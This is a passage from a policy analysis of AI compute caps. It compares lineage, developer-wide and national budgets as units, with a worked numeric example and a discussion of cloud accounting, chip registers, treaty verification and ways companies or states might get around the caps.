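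Under a cap on everything a developer trains, the 9 units count toward A's total for the year whichever model they helped, and no one has to track what A learned. The evidence is also simpler. Erben and colleagues point out that an estimate from chip use normally captures all computation, whatever the developer calls it. Under a lineage rule, that estimate is only a ceiling against which to check a smaller declared total, but under a developer cap it is close to the total being capped.

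### Minimum sizes and shared experiments

Counting every experiment means keeping records of very small jobs, so a regulator will want a minimum size. Applying the minimum to each job separately would fail here. If the minimum were 2 × 10²³ FLOP and all 800 of A's experiments were of average size, each would fall below it and all 8 units would go uncounted.

Erben and colleagues would let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together take less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the authority asks about them. They chose 20% because their two methods of estimating compute still differ from their average by about that much. This tolerance is generous for a cap, because if a fifth of the total can go uncounted, a limit of 5 allows 6.25. The Commission's 30% tolerance in a developer's own estimate would allow 6.5, and the Forum's 5% tolerance for approximations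 would allow about 5.3.

An allowance based on the cap would be tighter and easier to plan for. If small jobs went uncounted until they totaled 5% of the limit, or 0.25 units, 25 of A's experiments of average size would be exempt and the other 775 would count.

A regulator could also do without the records by adding a standard overhead, as Cottier and colleagues did when they multiplied final-run compute by a factor to estimate the cost of development. With their median factor of 2.2, A's 2.5 units of pre-training and post-training would count as 5.5. But multiplying every total by 2.2 has the same effect as dividing the cap by 2.2, and A would have no reason to run fewer experiments, since its count would stay the same.

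If experiments do count, a developer with several models has to divide them up. The usual way is pro rata. If E is the compute used on experiments and w(i) the compute used directly on model i, then

charge to model i = E × w(i) ÷ Σ w(k), where the sum runs over all the developer's models.

If A had also trained an unrelated model this year with 2.5 units, the same as M0's pre-training and M1's post-training combined, each family would be charged half of the 9 units, or 4.5. With five such families, each would be charged 1.8. A developer could therefore lower the charge on its strongest model by training more models beside it. The charge would also depend on models that don't exist yet, because this year's experiments inform next year's runs. The regulator could fix the figures at the end of each year, but after a year without any models it would have no model to charge and would have to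 carry the experiments forward.

Pro rata allocation suits factory costs, because a machine-hour spent on one product is not available for another. Knowledge is not used up in this way. Once A has found the best settings, all five families can use them in full, so dividing the 9 units by five understates what each family gained. On that reasoning, every model's ledger should include all 9 units. The ledgers would then add up to more compute than A used, but this causes no error under a lineage cap, which compares each model with the limit separately.

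### The worked example

The table shows M2's ledger when the experiments and the abandoned run count in full, under two rules for ancestors. The limit is 5.

| Work counted besides ancestors | Weight descent only | Weight and data descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5, legal | 7, illegal |
| The abandoned run | 4.5, legal | 8, illegal |
| The 800 experiments | 11.5, illegal | 15, illegal |
| Both | 12.5, illegal | 16, illegal |

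Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Erben and colleagues would count the experiments or the abandoned run. The European Commission and Aguirre would also count neither if people had read the results and chosen the settings, but would probably count the experiments if a program had chosen the settings. Casper and colleagues would count both. The test of whether A would have released the weights adds only the abandoned run, and only if A had meant to release that model. If data descent counts, M2 is over the limit even without the experiments, but if only weight descent counts, M2 is over the limit only when the experiments are included.

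The 16 units in the last row are all the compute A has ever used: 3 on the teacher T, 8 on experiments, 1 on the abandoned run, 2 on M0, 0.5 on generating data, 0.5 on M1 and 1 on M2. The widest lineage rule has therefore become a developer total, and it is stricter than an annual budget because it never resets to zero. Starting again from random weights would no longer clear A's count, since any new model would use what A had learned from its experiments and abandoned run and would begin with at least 9 units. The rule would also assign 16 units to B's model M3, although B has used only 1.

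## A developer's total training compute as the unit

A cap on a developer counts all the compute the company uses to develop models, so developer A's 800 experiments and its abandoned run are included in full.

### Annual and lifetime totals

The total can cover one year or the company's whole history. If J is the set of all development jobs that a developer has run, and c(j, y) is the number of FLOP that job j used in year y, then

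annual total D(y) = Σ c(j, y), where the sum runs over every j in J,

lifetime total = the sum of D(y) over every year since the company's founding.

A run that starts in November and ends in February adds to both years. Compute for serving users stays out of J.

An annual cap limits how fast a developer can use training compute. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, about 1,600 H100s working all year perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an annual cap of that size works much like a limit on how many chips a company can run year-round for development. As with successive runs, counting over any twelve consecutive months is stricter than counting by calendar year, but either way the compute behind a family of models could grow by 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

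A lifetime cap permanently stops a developer from training models once it reaches the limit, while a new company starts with its full allowance. The longest-established developers would have to stop first, and their researchers would have a strong reason to leave and found new companies. An annual cap is therefore more practical if the cap is meant to last.

### The argument for regulating companies

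The argument for this unit comes mainly from supporters of entity-based regulation, which regulates AI companies instead of individual models. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that models are too unstable to be the basic unit, because developers update their weights almost weekly and researchers are working on models that would keep learning while in use. Ball expects the company, an older concept, to stay useful for longer. Rules for companies can also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

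Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare AI with drugs and banking. A drug seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does after producing it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. In banking, a failure in a company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, which is why much of the regulation applies to the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking.

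Their most useful argument for designing a compute cap concerns what to include when counting a single model's compute. Some of the questions are familiar, such as whether to count synthetic data or training repeated after a failure. Another concerns automated research. Suppose a developer uses a large model to discover a better architecture, then trains a small model with it. The small model inherits no weights or training data from the large one, but much of its ability comes from the large model's research. The developer might then use the small model to discover an architecture for a third, and a lineage rule would have to specify how far the chain extends. A developer total avoids this problem as long as one company does all the work, because it includes the compute used for the research and for training every model.

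Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to small models that perform unusually well. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model. A developer total at least includes the training compute of all the small models, although it doesn't count how many copies are running.

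### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A company's final training runs can get smaller while it uses more compute overall than ever. This probably happened at OpenAI in 2025, when GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving from the methods behind reasoning models by supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training. Tripling post-training compute also helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and on these figures it would cost an extra $4 million instead of an extra $400 million.

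OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not have enough good post-training data, or enough time and compute for experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models. It was also under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding. So OpenAI extended post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. If this account is right, compute for experiments was one of the main constraints, and a cap on final runs would not have counted it.

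OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose by about 80% from 2024 to 2025 if the company spread its research costs over two years, as Epoch AI assumed. If it spread them over four, the 2024 total would be $7 billion, and the projected $9 billion for 2025 would be an increase of about 30%.

Later estimates of chip use also point to growth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. About half of its compute went to research and development in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. Even if OpenAI had used all its chips for research and development at the end of 2024, half of its capacity a year later would be more than twice as much.

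None of this shows how much compute GPT-5 itself took to develop, because the company's total includes research for later models and other products. The two measures may also not diverge for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute of this kind was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, after which developers could no longer scale it cheaply. Still, the comparison shows that counting only single runs under a cap can indicate a slowdown in a year when the developer is speeding up.

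### One large model or many small ones

A developer cap doesn't limit any single model, so a company can put its whole allowance into one. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development spending. A cap set at that year's total would have allowed a single run costing about ten times as much as all those final runs together.

To concentrate compute in this way, a developer has to give up experiments. Suppose A had to stay within 5 units this year. By cancelling all its experiments and avoiding the abandoned run, it could double M0's pre-training from 2 units to 4, with 1 unit left for generating data and post-training. But if the experiments would have produced the whole threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, A would be giving up a threefold improvement for a twofold one. The trade looks better if other companies publish their findings.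 A developer could also use one year's allowance for research and all of the next year's for a single run, which is a serious weakness if the cap is meant to prevent one very dangerous model.

Conversely, a cap can catch a company that trains many harmless models. If one company trains a single general model with 5 units and another trains fifty specialised models for weather, speech and biology with 0.2 units each, the second has used 10 units and broken the cap. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute might exclude such specialised models, since it covers only work on models that learn from extensive, diverse data and that the developer intends, or should expect, to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Under a cap, however, developers would have a strong incentive to describe general models as specialised, and the regulator would have to judge their intentions.

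Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise against general company-level thresholds because measures such as the number of employees would miss small but important developers like DeepSeek and include large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. This objection is much weaker against total development compute, which measures only a company's AI work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also doubt that compute predicts risk well enough to stand alone as a threshold, which applies whichever unit a cap counts.

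Ball and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies will miss many of the developers that matter. They think such rules would still be necessary but no longer sufficient.

### A trigger for duties or a ceiling

None of these authors proposes a ceiling on a company's compute. Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a trigger for legal duties. Their illustrative statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, without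 endorsing any. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds only as a way to decide who must meet requirements such as disclosure or outside assessment.

Casper and colleagues take no position on what a threshold should require, but they suggest that regulators may prefer to cover developers or families of models, since repeating the same requirements for many near-identical models could be wasteful. Among the proposals to limit a company's compute directly, Larsen and Dean's comes closest to using this unit, but it limits capabilities research to 15% of the company's compute and sets no FLOP total.

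The case for regulating companies therefore only partly supports a ceiling. Company-level regulation and a ceiling both benefit from a stable unit and from not having to attribute research to particular models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's other reasons concern how a company behaves, such as whether it protects dangerous algorithms from theft or guards against sabotage by its own staff, and a company that uses 4 units can be as careless as one that uses 12.

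A ceiling also creates a problem that a trigger does not. Each new company gets its own allowance, so ten developers under a cap of 5 units a year can use 50 between them, even if every company is honest and independent. The cap therefore limits each company's pace but not the industry's.

### Who counts as the developer

Because every developer gets an allowance, companies would have a reason to split up. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splits to be obvious among the few companies at the frontier, and point to areas of law that already deal with them. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", holding owners responsible for what their company did, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat nominally separate companies as one employer. Banking regulators use tests of common control to decide which companies belong together. The banking approach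 fits a cap best, because developers book chips well ahead and need to know by then which companies' compute will be counted together.

Subsidiaries are the simplest case, since a common-control test would count their training compute with their parent's. The rule must also define how much of a corporate group counts as the developer. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parents with enormous numbers of chips, which the parents also use for other AI work and, in Google's case, rent out. If only the laboratory counted as the developer, another division could train a model outside the cap. Counting the whole group closes that gap but includes many models with no connection to the frontier.

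Developers could use joint ventures to combine their allowances. Suppose that next year B and C pre-train a model together with 8 units, and B uses 1 more unit for M3. If the rule divides the joint work equally, B has a total of 5 and C has 4, so both are within the limit, although neither could legally have trained the model alone. Corporate carbon accounts can similarly divide a joint venture's emissions by ownership, or assign them to whoever controls it. A cap would work better if each partner had to count all 8 units, which would put B at 9 and C at 8, both over the limit.

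Casper and colleagues go further and treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. That suits companies that do all their AI work together, but it would be harsh on two that share a single project, because the compute from their unrelated work would be combined too. It also misses informal cooperation. A rule could cover that by requiring any company that receives another's unpublished weights for further training to count the compute used to produce them.

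Casper and colleagues would count the compute that a developer causes others to use through its purchases, as well as the compute it uses itself. If a contractor generates training data to order, that compute would count toward the customer's total. The compute used to train a teacher model specially for one customer should also count toward that customer's total, but the contractor's earlier training of a general model that it sells to everyone would count toward the contractor's own.

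A cloud customer's total should include the compute it uses, whoever owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a rule based on ownership would attribute most of their compute to companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which has built data centres for its own AI developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), now rents some capacity to Anthropic and Google, so compute in one data centre can count toward the totals of several competing developers.

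Spin-offs and mergers are fairly simple under an annual total, because only the current year's compute has to be reassigned. Under a lifetime total, a spin-off that takes weights or unpublished methods should also take on a copy of the parent's entire total. Otherwise, A could move its best team into a new company whose total starts at zero. Researchers who leave with only what they remember should not inherit the total, because that would effectively prevent them from starting a company. If two companies with lifetime totals of 4 and 3 merged, they would be permanently over the limit of 5.

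### Usage records from cloud providers

A regulator can start from records that cloud providers already keep for billing, a method that *Governing Through the Cloud* calls compute accounting. Suppose A rents 5,000 H100s from one provider for the whole year.

1. The provider establishes who the customer is. Customers can falsify names, addresses and payment details, so for the few very large customers the paper suggests borrowing the stricter checks that banks make on high-risk clients, including who ultimately owns the company. These checks can reveal that two accounts belong to one developer.
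2. It calculates a theoretical budget by the hardware method, with an assumed average fraction of peak speed. If that fraction is one-half, A's budget is 5,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds × 0.5 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15.6 units. This takes only billing data, which customers can hardly alter.
3. It replaces the assumption with measurements, giving an empirical budget. Counters on the chips record the work they do. Without access to the counters, a provider can estimate the work from electricity use, though less exactly because power does not rise in proportion to output. If A's chips averaged 45% of peak speed, the budget falls to 14 units.
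4. It sorts the work into design experiments, training, later enhancement and deployment. If 2 of A's units went to serving users, 12 remain for development.
5. A regulator adds the figures from all of A's providers. The paper wants providers to estimate both the speed available to a customer and its total operations, because a customer might train one model partly with each of several providers.

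A developer's total includes every development job, so the main uncertainty, and a large one, is how much of the compute served users. At OpenAI, serving took about half of all compute in 2025, so if a tenth of the serving were really development, the development total would be a tenth higher than recorded. Large training runs are fairly distinctive, with steady chip use, regular traffic between chips and little traffic to the outside. The paper cites classifiers that sorted AI workloads by model architecture with 95% accuracy, but researchers had run most of the test workloads themselves under fairly uniform conditions. It warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

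Generating training data is harder to distinguish from serving, because in both cases the chips run a finished model. A's 0.5 units of data generation with T would look much like ordinary use. One difference is that answers to customers leave the data centre, while training data usually doesn't. Providers already measure outgoing traffic, and some bill for it. When a developer uses its own models for research, most of their output also stays inside, and that compute belongs in the development total.

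The safest rule would count all compute as development unless the developer proves that the compute served users. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report with an entry for each development activity. A developer cap would also need an entry for serving, which an auditor could compare with customers' usage and payments. Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because a developer that buys a service has an invoice for it but may not know how much compute it used. A company's accounts could similarly help to reveal compute missing from its total.

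Developers with their own data centres have no independent cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* would still require them to keep the same records for internal use, but a regulator would be relying on the company it is checking. The regulator would need to know how many chips the company holds, which limits how much the company could have computed.

### Public estimates of chip use

Public information on chip holdings mostly concerns owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies from vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. That is useful for a regulator looking for cloud providers, but most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has also estimated use, drawing on companies' figures for electrical power, financial filings, outside analysts and its own study of data centres. Its estimates for December 2025,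 in H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures can show rough scale and growth. OpenAI, the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over time, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold. The figures are also good enough to detect a large violation of a low cap. Even at the low end of its range, and at the chip speed MIRI assumes, SpaceXAI would pass 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 weeks using 1% of its chips.

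Outside estimates of developers' total compute are not good enough to check compliance with a cap near the companies' actual use. The high estimate for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the low one, largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI work. The totals also combine the compute used to develop models with the compute used to serve them to users. Epoch AI separates the two only for OpenAI, and only roughly.

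Using the December fleet to estimate OpenAI's compute for all of 2025 would also overstate it. If the fleet grew at a constant rate during the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the December number. On the same assumption about speed, that average fleet could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the year. If half went to development, that would be 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 28 times the estimate for Grok 4's training run.

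### The worked example

The table gives each developer's total in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a limit of 5.

| Total | Last year | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, annual | 3, legal | 12, illegal | 1, legal |
| A, lifetime | 3, legal | 15, illegal | 16, illegal |
| B, annual | 0, legal | 0, legal | 1, legal |
| C, annual | 0, legal | 3, legal | 0, legal |

If A worked at a steady pace this year, it would use 1 unit a month and have to stop at the end of May under the annual cap. Under the lifetime cap, it would begin the year with 3 units already used, so it would have to stop at the end of February and could not train M2 later. A developer cap that left out the experiments and the abandoned run would count only 3 units for the year, so it would permit everything A did.

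Next year, the annual cap allows A to train M2 with 1 unit, although A has used 15 units by then and M2 benefits from that work. B's total is also 1, because B did not supply any of the compute used to train M1, the model it starts from.

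## A state's compute over a period as the unit

Developer C used 3 units of compute this year (of 10²⁵ FLOP each) and stayed under its own limit of 5. But C and developer A both work in state X, and together they used 15. A national budget limits the total training compute for which one state answers during a period, usually a year. If J(s) is the set of development jobs that the rule assigns to state s, again leaving out compute for serving users, and c(j, y) has the same meaning as in a developer's total, then

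N(s, y) = Σ c(j, y) ≤ L(s, y), where the sum runs over every j in J(s).

The limit L depends on s because states can have different budgets. A state's total includes compute used by its own laboratories and armed forces as well as by its companies.

### Budgets, chip limits and speed limits

A chip limit restricts how many chips a state may hold, a speed limit restricts how many FLOP per second they may perform, and a budget restricts the total FLOP they may perform over the year. Al Ramiah and colleagues list limits on chip production and quotas for compute use as separate rules, and note that regulatory proposals include figures such as 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips.

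About 100,000 H100-equivalents have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, since MIRI's draft agreement defines one as 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a state's 100,000 chips averaged half their peak speed, they would use up a budget of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, and development would have to stop for the rest of the year. A speed limit with the same annual total would hold the state to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the output of about 3,200 chips at half their peak speed, so the state would need the whole year to use the same budget.

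A limit of 3,200 chips would have the same effect on training, but it would also restrict serving. Its advantage is that it would leave a state little hardware with which to break the agreement suddenly, whereas under a budget the state would keep all 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk in the draft agreement because they want people to be able to keep using existing models. They would let the agreement's governing council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile them before withdrawing.

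Chips could one day enforce a state's budget. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform a licensed amount of training, measured in time or FLOP, and then need new permission. If a state's licences added up to its budget, the state could exceed that budget only by tampering with chips or using unlicensed ones. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms secure enough for this are probably two to five years away.

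### Territory or control

A rule can count toward a state's total every job run on chips within its borders, as national emissions inventories count most emissions, or every job run by developers under its authority, wherever the chips are.

The choice matters because companies increasingly compute abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that demand for compute is growing too fast for American and allied firms to keep all their data centres in the United States, and that they will build where power is cheap. The framework was an American export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration moved to rescind that May. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, it capped exports of compute to a middle tier of countries and required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States.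 The rule therefore considered both the location of the chips and the nationality of the firm, but it counted chips, not FLOP.

Suppose a French developer rents chips that an American company owns in a data centre in the Gulf. The compute counts towards the Gulf state's total under the territorial rule, France's under the control rule and the United States' under a rule based on ownership. The control rule can also be unclear, as with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent.

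The territorial rule is easier to check because the host state has legal power over the data centre. But a developer could rent chips in a state with unused allowance, or in one outside the agreement, and bring the finished weights home. The control rule counts that compute against the developer's home state, but that state may have no right to inspect the foreign data centre.

The MIRI draft requires each state to prevent forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions". This wording works for a prohibition, since two states can forbid the same run. Under a budget, it would count an ordinary cross-border rental twice, once for the state where the chips are and once for the state with jurisdiction over the customer.

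A workable rule might count compute toward the host state's total unless the developer's home state has agreed in writing to count it toward its own. The host would have a reason to find out who its large customers are, because any compute no other state accepted would count toward its total. The rule would also cover customers from outside the agreement, who could still rent monitored chips in member states under MIRI's draft.

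### Setting and dividing the shares

The members also have to agree on the size of each state's budget. Equal budgets are simplest for two rivals, as in the arms treaty START I, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. Giving every country an equal budget would be a mistake, because a hundred states with 5 units each could together use 500, and companies would look for countries that weren't using their own budgets. If states could sell allowances, as they can in some carbon markets, the unused allowances would reach frontier developers even faster.

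Shares based on past use avoid that problem but reward the states that trained most before the agreement. They also depend heavily on the base year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so a baseline from the end of that year would give the United States far more than one from a year earlier. If negotiators chose a future base year, each state would have a reason to train as much as possible until then.

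The United States and China disagree about more than the choice of year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would slow AI development only if China does not overtake the United States and its allies. Equal budgets would remove the American advantage in compute, while shares based on past use would preserve it in a treaty that China would have to sign. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their proposed agreement. A budget quantifies this conflict but does not resolve it.

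Each state must then divide its budget among its developers. If state X had 5 units this year and shared them in proportion to what A and C wanted, A would get 4 and C would get 1. A could still use 3 units to make M1, with 1 left for experiments. If X divided the budget equally, each would get 2.5, too little for A to make M1 or for C to do all its own training. An auction would favour the company with the most money.

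A government could also decide for itself which companies get the compute, which would give it considerable power over its AI industry. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, notes in *How to pace the US frontier* that a compute-based slowdown applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish a company it dislikes. That is true of the fixed percentages the project proposes, but would not be true of a national budget that officials divide at their discretion.

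### Saving and borrowing

A budget can let states carry unused compute into the next year. With r as the fraction that carries over,

next year's allowance = L + r × (this year's allowance − compute used this year).

If a state may also borrow, the term in brackets can be negative, and the state repays out of its next allowance.

Suppose a state with 5 units a year uses nothing for four years. If all its savings carry over, it can use 25 units in the fifth year, half the estimate for Grok 4. Algorithms also improve, and at the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, a unit saved for a year does as much work as three would have done a year earlier. Setting r at one-third cancels this gain and keeps the allowance from rising above 7.5 units.

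The same argument seems to discourage borrowing only by states that expect to repay, because a unit repaid next year would have achieved three times as much as the unit borrowed now. A state that intends to leave the agreement never repays. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws, and borrowed compute would add to that state's head start. A cap meant to prevent dangerous models should therefore allow little or no borrowing beyond a small margin for measurement error.

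If states cannot save unused allowance for later years, they have a reason to use it up each December, even on training of little value. As with runs and developers, a calendar-year count also lets a state use two years' allowances back to back around the new year. On 100,000 H100-equivalents at half speed, using two allowances of 5 units each would take only about 23 days. A rolling twelve-month count prevents this, but the inspector then needs dated records instead of yearly totals.

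### From chips to FLOP

An inspector who knows how many chips a state has can estimate how much they could compute:

100,000 chips × 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

This is an estimate of typical use, not a ceiling. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and MIRI's rule counts each 8-bit operation in full, so the same chips could reach 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they also ran at full speed all year, the total would be 6.2 × 10²⁷, four times the original estimate. An inspector who wants to rule out a violation from chip counts alone has to use that highest figure.

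Scher and colleagues' draft would supply most of the data on chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities open to inspection and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. States would update the register at least every 90 days, and they would have to give 14 days' notice and then get approval before transferring any chips. Chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not lower its total by claiming that some had broken.

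The transfer notices matter for a budget because fleets grow quickly. If a state had 100,000 chips in the first quarter and added 50,000 at the start of each later quarter, it would average 175,000 over the year, and the estimate would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If one quarter's 50,000 new chips went unrecorded for 90 days, the inspector would miss about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost four times the budget of 5 × 10²⁵.

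Small clusters are a larger problem for a budget than for a cap on runs. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft leaves unmonitored, is too slow to matter alone, but many of them could add substantially to a national total. Two hundred, which would cost around $100 million, could perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at the speed assumed above. A state would need to estimate their use from sales records or leave part of its budget unused to allow for them.

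The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think states could find data centres of different sizes, and how much compute one centre of each size could add in a year.

| H100-equivalents | Finding the data centre | Compute per year (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 156 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.6 |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 0.16 |

A single hidden centre with 1,000 chips would therefore exceed the budget by a third if the state had already used it up.

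### How many chips there are

The best recent public figures are by company. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five large American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running for a year at half speed, that many chips would perform almost 10²⁹ FLOP, about 190 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, though much of this compute goes to serving users. The figures leave out Chinese developers and everyone else who uses such chips, and they are grouped by who uses the chips, not by the country where the chips are. A control rule could start from such estimates, but a territorial rule would need a count of data centres by country.

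No comparable measurement exists of the chips that nobody has accounted for. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, track chips and monitor data centres. A summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the tracked share at 98.5%. That figure describes a future the project recommends, so it is not evidence about chips today.

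Tracking 98.5% of 6.1 million chips would still miss about 92,000, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. That is nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 4 and almost 30 times a budget of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so their draft requires states to locate existing chips as well as track new ones from the factory.

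### Separating training from serving

The state with 100,000 chips could perform about 156 units a year, and its budget is 5. It stays within the budget only if development uses no more than about 3% of that capacity. For OpenAI in 2025, that share was about half. If inspectors mistook training for serving in 5% of the state's compute, the error would be about 8 units, more than the whole budget.

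The draft agreement's rules for monitoring chips include some ways to reduce the error. Inspectors could repeat some of the work that operators declare. They could also require slow cables on chips used only to serve users, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than serving does. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off. The draft allows less intrusive checks in sensitive facilities such as military data centres, even though a state would be most likely to hide training in a military data centre.

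Even with slow cables, serving can produce training data, because a developer can save the conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on logs from serving customers and not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A national budget would need similar rules, or developers could generate training data with uncounted compute. Counting all compute would avoid having to separate training from serving, but it would limit people's use of finished models as much as the training of new ones.

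### What the 2026 plans would limit

National compute budgets would suit the international slowdown that many people in the industry called for in 2026, but the best-known calls did not propose them. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter specifies no unit of compute, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it did not ask for a stop or a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use.

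Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and proposes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. His list of steps does not include a way to measure that rate, and he adds that pacing does not mean halting training. The sequel calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors. These are not limits on FLOP per second. The economics blog Noahpinion describes the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the pacing debate. A limit on that use could leave a state's training total unchanged.

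The quantities the AI Futures Project proposes are shares of each company's compute. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research with published results, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. An alternative would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Neither proposal sets a national total. On Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, 5% of the company's chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and 5% of its chips a year later could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷, or 4.5 times as much.

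Chip controls come closer to a national limit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, and that American restrictions on chip exports are essential to that lead. Such restrictions let one state limit another's chips without limiting its own. Amodei mentions a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to establish in September 2026. Such a channel could help with a later bargain over compute, but it doesn't limit compute itself.

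### What a national budget can and cannot control

Inspectors can check a national budget, like a developer cap, with little knowledge of any one model. They have to know how many chips a state has, how heavily they are used and how much of that use is for development. A state's rivals could therefore check its total without reading its code or training data.

A cap on a state's yearly compute also limits the whole country's pace. Under a developer cap, each new company brings a new allowance, but under a state cap it has to take its share from the state's existing budget. If every state with chips joins and the count is accurate, the sum of the national budgets is the most training the world can do in a year. For two rivals worried about falling behind, this is probably the unit's most useful property.

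A state budget is no better than a developer cap at stopping one dangerous model. Suppose the five American developers used half their compute for development, as OpenAI did. A budget that halved their development compute would still allow about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for one run almost 50 times the size of Grok 4's. A budget might also encourage such a run if a government responded to scarcity by combining its developers into one national project.

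Like any fixed cap, a budget also allows more capability each year as algorithms improve, and this progress affects the chip register too. Scher and colleagues write that the cluster size inspectors must monitor falls threefold a year if they want to keep the same assurance about capability. Starting at 16 H100-equivalents, it would fall below a single H100 within three years. They add that progress can come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture now common in language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold.

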